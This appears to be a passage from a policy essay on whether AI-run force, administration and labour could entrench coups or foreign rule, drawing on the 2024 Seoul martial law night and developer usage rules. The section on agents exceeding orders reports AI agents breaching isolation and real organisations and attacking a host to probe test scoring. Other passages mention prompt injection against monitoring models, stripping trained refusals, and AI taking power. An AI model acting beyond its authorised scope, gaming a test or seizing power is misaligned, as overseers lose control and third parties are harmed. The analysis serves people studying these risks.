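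Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting. In their account, each ministry or army replaces people because machines are cheaper or because a rival state has already done so, and the government gradually stops needing its citizens. AI officials would also take no bribes and build no followings of their own. This holds only if the government can control the AI, an important condition that Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing.

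| What full replacement would take | What exists in 2026 | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Remote-controlled turrets, drones that can finish an attack without an operator, police robots that follow suspects | Robots that can hold a town, search houses and guard prisoners without soldiers |
| Administration | Language models that draft, sort and summarise for officials and armed forces | Ministries and courts that run without officials |
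| Loyalty | Models that usually follow instructions and sometimes go beyond them | Machines that stay loyal to one ruler or state for decades |
| Labour | Software that does some office work, driverless trucks in some mines | Machines that can replace most of a territory's workers |

### When the ruler is foreign

The argument changes when the ruler is foreign. A coup plotter needs machines that will break the law out of loyalty to one person, which is probably the hardest step to achieve in a democracy. A foreign power may not need this step, only machines that obey its government, because its own law may permit the occupation.

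Forethought recommends that no single official should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy their AI from several independent developers. These safeguards could stop a rogue president, but they would not protect a foreign people if the hegemon's president, legislature and generals all wanted to keep control over them.

In other respects, foreign rule is harder to automate than a coup. An occupation covers a whole country for decades, while a coup may be over in a few days and mostly concerns the capital. The occupier's machines would need spare parts, electricity and communications in places where people want to destroy them. A ruler who could take power at home with a small robot force might still be far from able to hold a hostile territory of 40 million people.

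The effect of automated enforcement also depends on whom the machines replace. Foreign troops share little with the people they police, so replacing them would prevent relatively few refusals to act against the population. It would have a larger effect in the occupying country, where families would no longer lose sons in the occupation and fewer officers would come to resent it, as Portuguese officers did before 1974. Local police and officials share a language, relatives and often a grievance with the population, so their refusal threatens a foreign ruler more. They are also harder to replace because they know whom to believe. A hegemon would probably automate its own troops first, which would leave the local police as the main people who could still refuse.

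A client ruler, like any other ruler, might want machines in place of soldiers to be safe from mutiny. But if the hegemon supplies the machines and can give them orders, it can use them to remove him. A client who relied on the hegemon's software instead of human police and clerks would therefore have less bargaining power than the governments of Eastern Europe had with Moscow.

### The soldiers in Seoul, December 2024

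South Korea provides the main recent example of the human check. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a vote. His defence minister ordered the troops to remove and detain lawmakers, but the military refused, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). Lawmakers pushed past soldiers and police, and 190 of them voted at about 1 a.m. to lift the decree, according to Regan, Seo and Bae's *South Korea punishes former president who thought he could unravel democracy* (2026). Yoon gave in about three hours later.

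The troops could probably have prevented the vote. Park You-soo, a security officer at the Assembly, grabbed two of them and held on until they all fell to the floor. In The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026), he describes the soldiers as highly trained but clearly holding back. Tokson recalls that an opposition spokeswoman seized a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and the soldier backed down.

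Later court rulings suggest that the restraint was greater further down the ranks. *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending the troops and organising teams to arrest politicians. The national police chief also carried out orders he knew to be unlawful, according to a Constitutional Court ruling reported by Newsday.

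Even the best-known refusal is now disputed. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out, for telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly. Special prosecutors have since charged him with taking part in the insurrection. They argue that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he told the units at the bridge to leave their guns and blank rounds in the vehicles and take batons. Both accounts may be partly true, since an officer can pass on an order and then delay carrying it out.

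Delay was enough in Seoul because the lawmakers needed only about two and a half hours. Tokson argues that automated forces would not hesitate and that nobody could shame them. If so, machines could have changed the outcome without shooting anyone, by reaching the chamber quickly and blocking the doors. They might have failed, because Yoon's plan was confused and machines with unclear orders may do nothing useful. But a ruler who automated his forces would presumably give them clearer orders in advance.

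The soldiers had reasons for restraint that foreign troops would mostly lack. Park thought of them as public servants like himself and could not understand why fellow citizens had to fight. The Assembly's vote gave them a lawful reason to leave, and those who obeyed Yoon risked trial in a South Korean court. People under occupation rarely have a parliament whose votes bind the occupying army, or a court that can imprison its generals. The local police of a client state are more likely than foreign troops to show the restraint seen in Seoul.

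Officers who refuse orders can also be punished even when the coup fails. One counter-intelligence colonel had orders to deploy troops that night but delayed them instead of going to the assigned site. According to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s Defence Ministry punishes generals tied to Dec 3 martial law*, the ministry suspended him for two months for dereliction of duty.

### Strikes against a ruler who needs no workers

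Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when employers can replace workers with AI. Foreign rulers replaced strikers long before AI. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect coal owed as reparations, German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate. The occupiers brought in their own railway staff and gradually got more coal out. Meanwhile, the German government printed money to support the strikers, which helped destroy its currency. The government called off the resistance after eight months.

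Israel also reduced its dependence on Palestinian workers after the first Palestinian uprising. It restricted their entry in the early 1990s and recruited labourers from Thailand, Romania and other countries, around 100,000 by 1996. After that, Palestinians could do Israel much less damage by refusing to work there. AI would let a hegemon reduce its dependence on a subject population's workers without bringing in foreigners, who need housing and may also go on strike.

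How soon a hegemon could manage with few local workers depends on what the territory produces. Software can already do some office work, and some mining is automated too. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away, though it still needs people on site to maintain them. A hegemon that wanted only ore from a thinly populated region might need few local workers quite soon, but it would need robots far better than today's if it wanted the output of a large, varied economy.

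The hegemon would still need things that AI cannot make, such as land, minerals, water, ports, shipping routes and sites for military bases, power stations and data centres. Most of these are fixed in place, so people can sabotage them when striking no longer works. Pipelines and power lines are long and difficult to guard. But sabotage takes only a few people, so unlike a general strike, it does not show a hesitant policeman how many of his neighbours oppose the ruler. It can also bring reprisals on everyone else.

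If automation takes away a population's power to strike, the population could lose more than a way out of foreign rule. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. A foreign ruler that wanted a territory's resources but had no use for its people would have less reason to feed them, and might prefer to expel them. But a hegemon that had valued a territory mainly for its workers would have less reason to stay once automation replaced them.

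### Rules built into the machines

Machines might also refuse, if their developers trained them to. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should never help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society, even if Anthropic asks. The company compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

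These rules are broader than most legal protections because they are not limited to one country's citizens. Their weakness under foreign rule is the word "illegitimate", because a hegemon would describe its control as counter-terrorism or as help requested by a friendly government, and a model usually has only the information its user provides. Anthropic also acknowledges that its constitution covers its generally available models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

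China's 2023 regulations for AI services offered to the public forbid content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. A Chinese model that followed them would be more likely to refuse a request from a Uyghur activist than one from a police officer in Xinjiang.

A dispute in 2026 showed what can happen when a developer tries to limit how its own government uses its AI. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it (Urwin, 2026). The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in government projects. In August, federal judge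 Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was fighting a separate designation in another court.

Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but called the designation "illegal and baseless", according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Her ruling protects companies that criticise the government but does not require any company to refuse surveillance work. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF criticises Congress for leaving people's privacy to the choices of private companies.

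People outside the United States have even less protection. Anthropic's condition on surveillance covered only Americans, so even if the company won completely, the Pentagon could still use Claude to watch a foreign population. Its condition on autonomous weapons would protect foreigners too, but the Pentagon could buy from another developer. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* traces the dispute to the use of Claude in the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. If that report is right, one state has already used a commercial model to help seize the leader of another.

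A developer may also be unable to enforce its conditions after delivery. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic executive testified that Claude runs in isolated Pentagon systems where the company has no remote access and no kill switch. The company could refuse to supply the next version, but it could not withdraw the current one. The model's trained refusals would still work until someone with its weights removed them, as researchers have done to open-weight models with a little further training.

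Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports "law-following AI", which means training government AI systems to obey the law and not just the person giving instructions. It lists several unsolved problems, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action is likely to break them. It also suggests limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain areas. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

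How well law-following machines would protect a subordinate people depends on which laws the machines follow. A machine that followed the hegemon's law would enforce an annexation that the hegemon's parliament had approved. One that followed international law would protect them somewhat better. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to respect the territory's existing laws wherever possible, but the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows it to intern people for imperative reasons of security. Geofencing could even harm foreigners, since the proposal aims to prevent the weapons' use against domestic opponents and would leave the weapons usable abroad.

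Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI at all, because a machine is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. Law-following AI avoids part of this objection by relying on training instead of fear. But it still requires someone who can punish a government that trains its machines differently, and hegemons rarely face anyone who can.

### Agents that exceeded their orders

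The argument for replacing soldiers with machines depends on the machines obeying orders, but in 2026 some AI systems did not follow their instructions. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI agents, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

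These tests used software agents, not armed robots, but the results would still give a hegemon reason to worry. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so thousands could fail on the same day, whereas soldiers usually disobey for different reasons and at different times. Forethought raises a similar concern about security, since robots designed by the same AI may have the same vulnerabilities, and a rival that found one could disable or take over much of the force. It also considers the possibility that AI systems help a leader take power and then take it for themselves, which would end the foreign power's rule but leave the people under it no freer.

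These failures give no reason to expect that they would protect the people under control, and an agent that exceeds its authority may be more dangerous to a crowd than one that stays within it. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The agents had gone too far in pursuing a task, whereas the soldiers in Seoul had done less than they could. A policing system that a hegemon scored on arrests might similarly arrest people who had done nothing, or invent evidence against them.

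Subjects might exploit the machines' weaknesses. Language models sometimes obey instructions hidden in the text they read, so people could plant such instructions in messages they expect the authorities to monitor. But once the hegemon notices, it can change every copy of the model, which it cannot do with a conscripted army's sympathies. A more dependable benefit to subjects is that unreliability delays deployment. OpenAI held back a valuable product because it was unreliable, and armies have reason to be at least as careful with weapons. They may be less careful in a war, when Forethought expects governments to rush such systems into use.

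### Whether subordination could be locked in

Even perfectly obedient machines would not make subordination permanent if the hegemon's government later decided to end it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every relevant field, could prevent such a change of policy by keeping an institution's aims fixed for a very long time. They argue mainly that this would be technically possible, and say much less about how likely it is.

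Governments now change direction partly because leaders die and their successors want different things, and partly because officials reinterpret what they inherit. A computer could store a detailed record of the founders' aims and preserve it almost perfectly with error-correcting codes, which use extra data to detect and repair damage. AI systems would apply those aims to new situations, and other copies would check them against the original and replace any that had drifted. Keeping copies in many places could also help the institution survive local disasters. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant institution of this kind could last for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

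AI-enabled enforcement could make subordination permanent only if someone could build AGI and give it exactly the aims they chose, and if the institution using it were too strong for outsiders to overthrow. Nobody has met these conditions together. In tests, OpenAI could not reliably keep one model within its authorised scope, which is a far easier task than fixing a state's aims for a century. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* has since made the case in more detail.

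Rivalry is an obstacle because the institution must be dominant. If two or three powers have comparable AI, each can arm, recognise or supply the others' subordinates, and none can safely assume that its position will last. But rivals do not always do this. The United States did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, because it did not want to risk war with a nuclear power. Two powers with AGI could similarly leave each other's subordinates alone for a very long time, without either dominating the world.

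The diffusion of AI methods works more slowly. A people that could run a strong open-weight model might use it to find flaws in the hegemon's systems or plan around its surveillance. But the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides, and the hegemon may have newer models and thousands of times as many chips. It could also confiscate hardware in a territory it already controlled. Diffusion therefore helps a client government with its own data centres much more than people living under occupation.

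The effect of design errors is harder to assess. Error-correcting codes stop a stored aim from changing, but they cannot ensure that the founders wrote down what they meant, or that the aim will still make sense in a world they did not foresee. A badly designed system might collapse, which could free the people under it, or it might keep enforcing a mistake that nobody still had the authority to correct. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that capable AI could work out what the founders would have wanted, but this is plausible only if the founders had succeeded in aligning the AI with their wishes.

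The most serious obstacle to permanent foreign rule is political change in the ruling country. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a government could prevent such change, but the government would have to want to. A president who permanently fixed policy towards a subordinate territory would bind every later government, including any he hoped to lead. If the ruling country holds free elections, a later government could order the machines to withdraw, and obedient machines would do so. The technology for fixing policy permanently could also stop later leaders from breaking a promise of independence.

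Forethought's argument about coups also matters to the peoples that the hegemon rules, because a coup in the hegemon's capital could end free elections, which are an obstacle to permanent rule. A one-party state would start without that obstacle, but it would still have to solve the problem of succession. China's Communist Party stayed in power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but within a few years it had abandoned much of what he had tried to make permanent.
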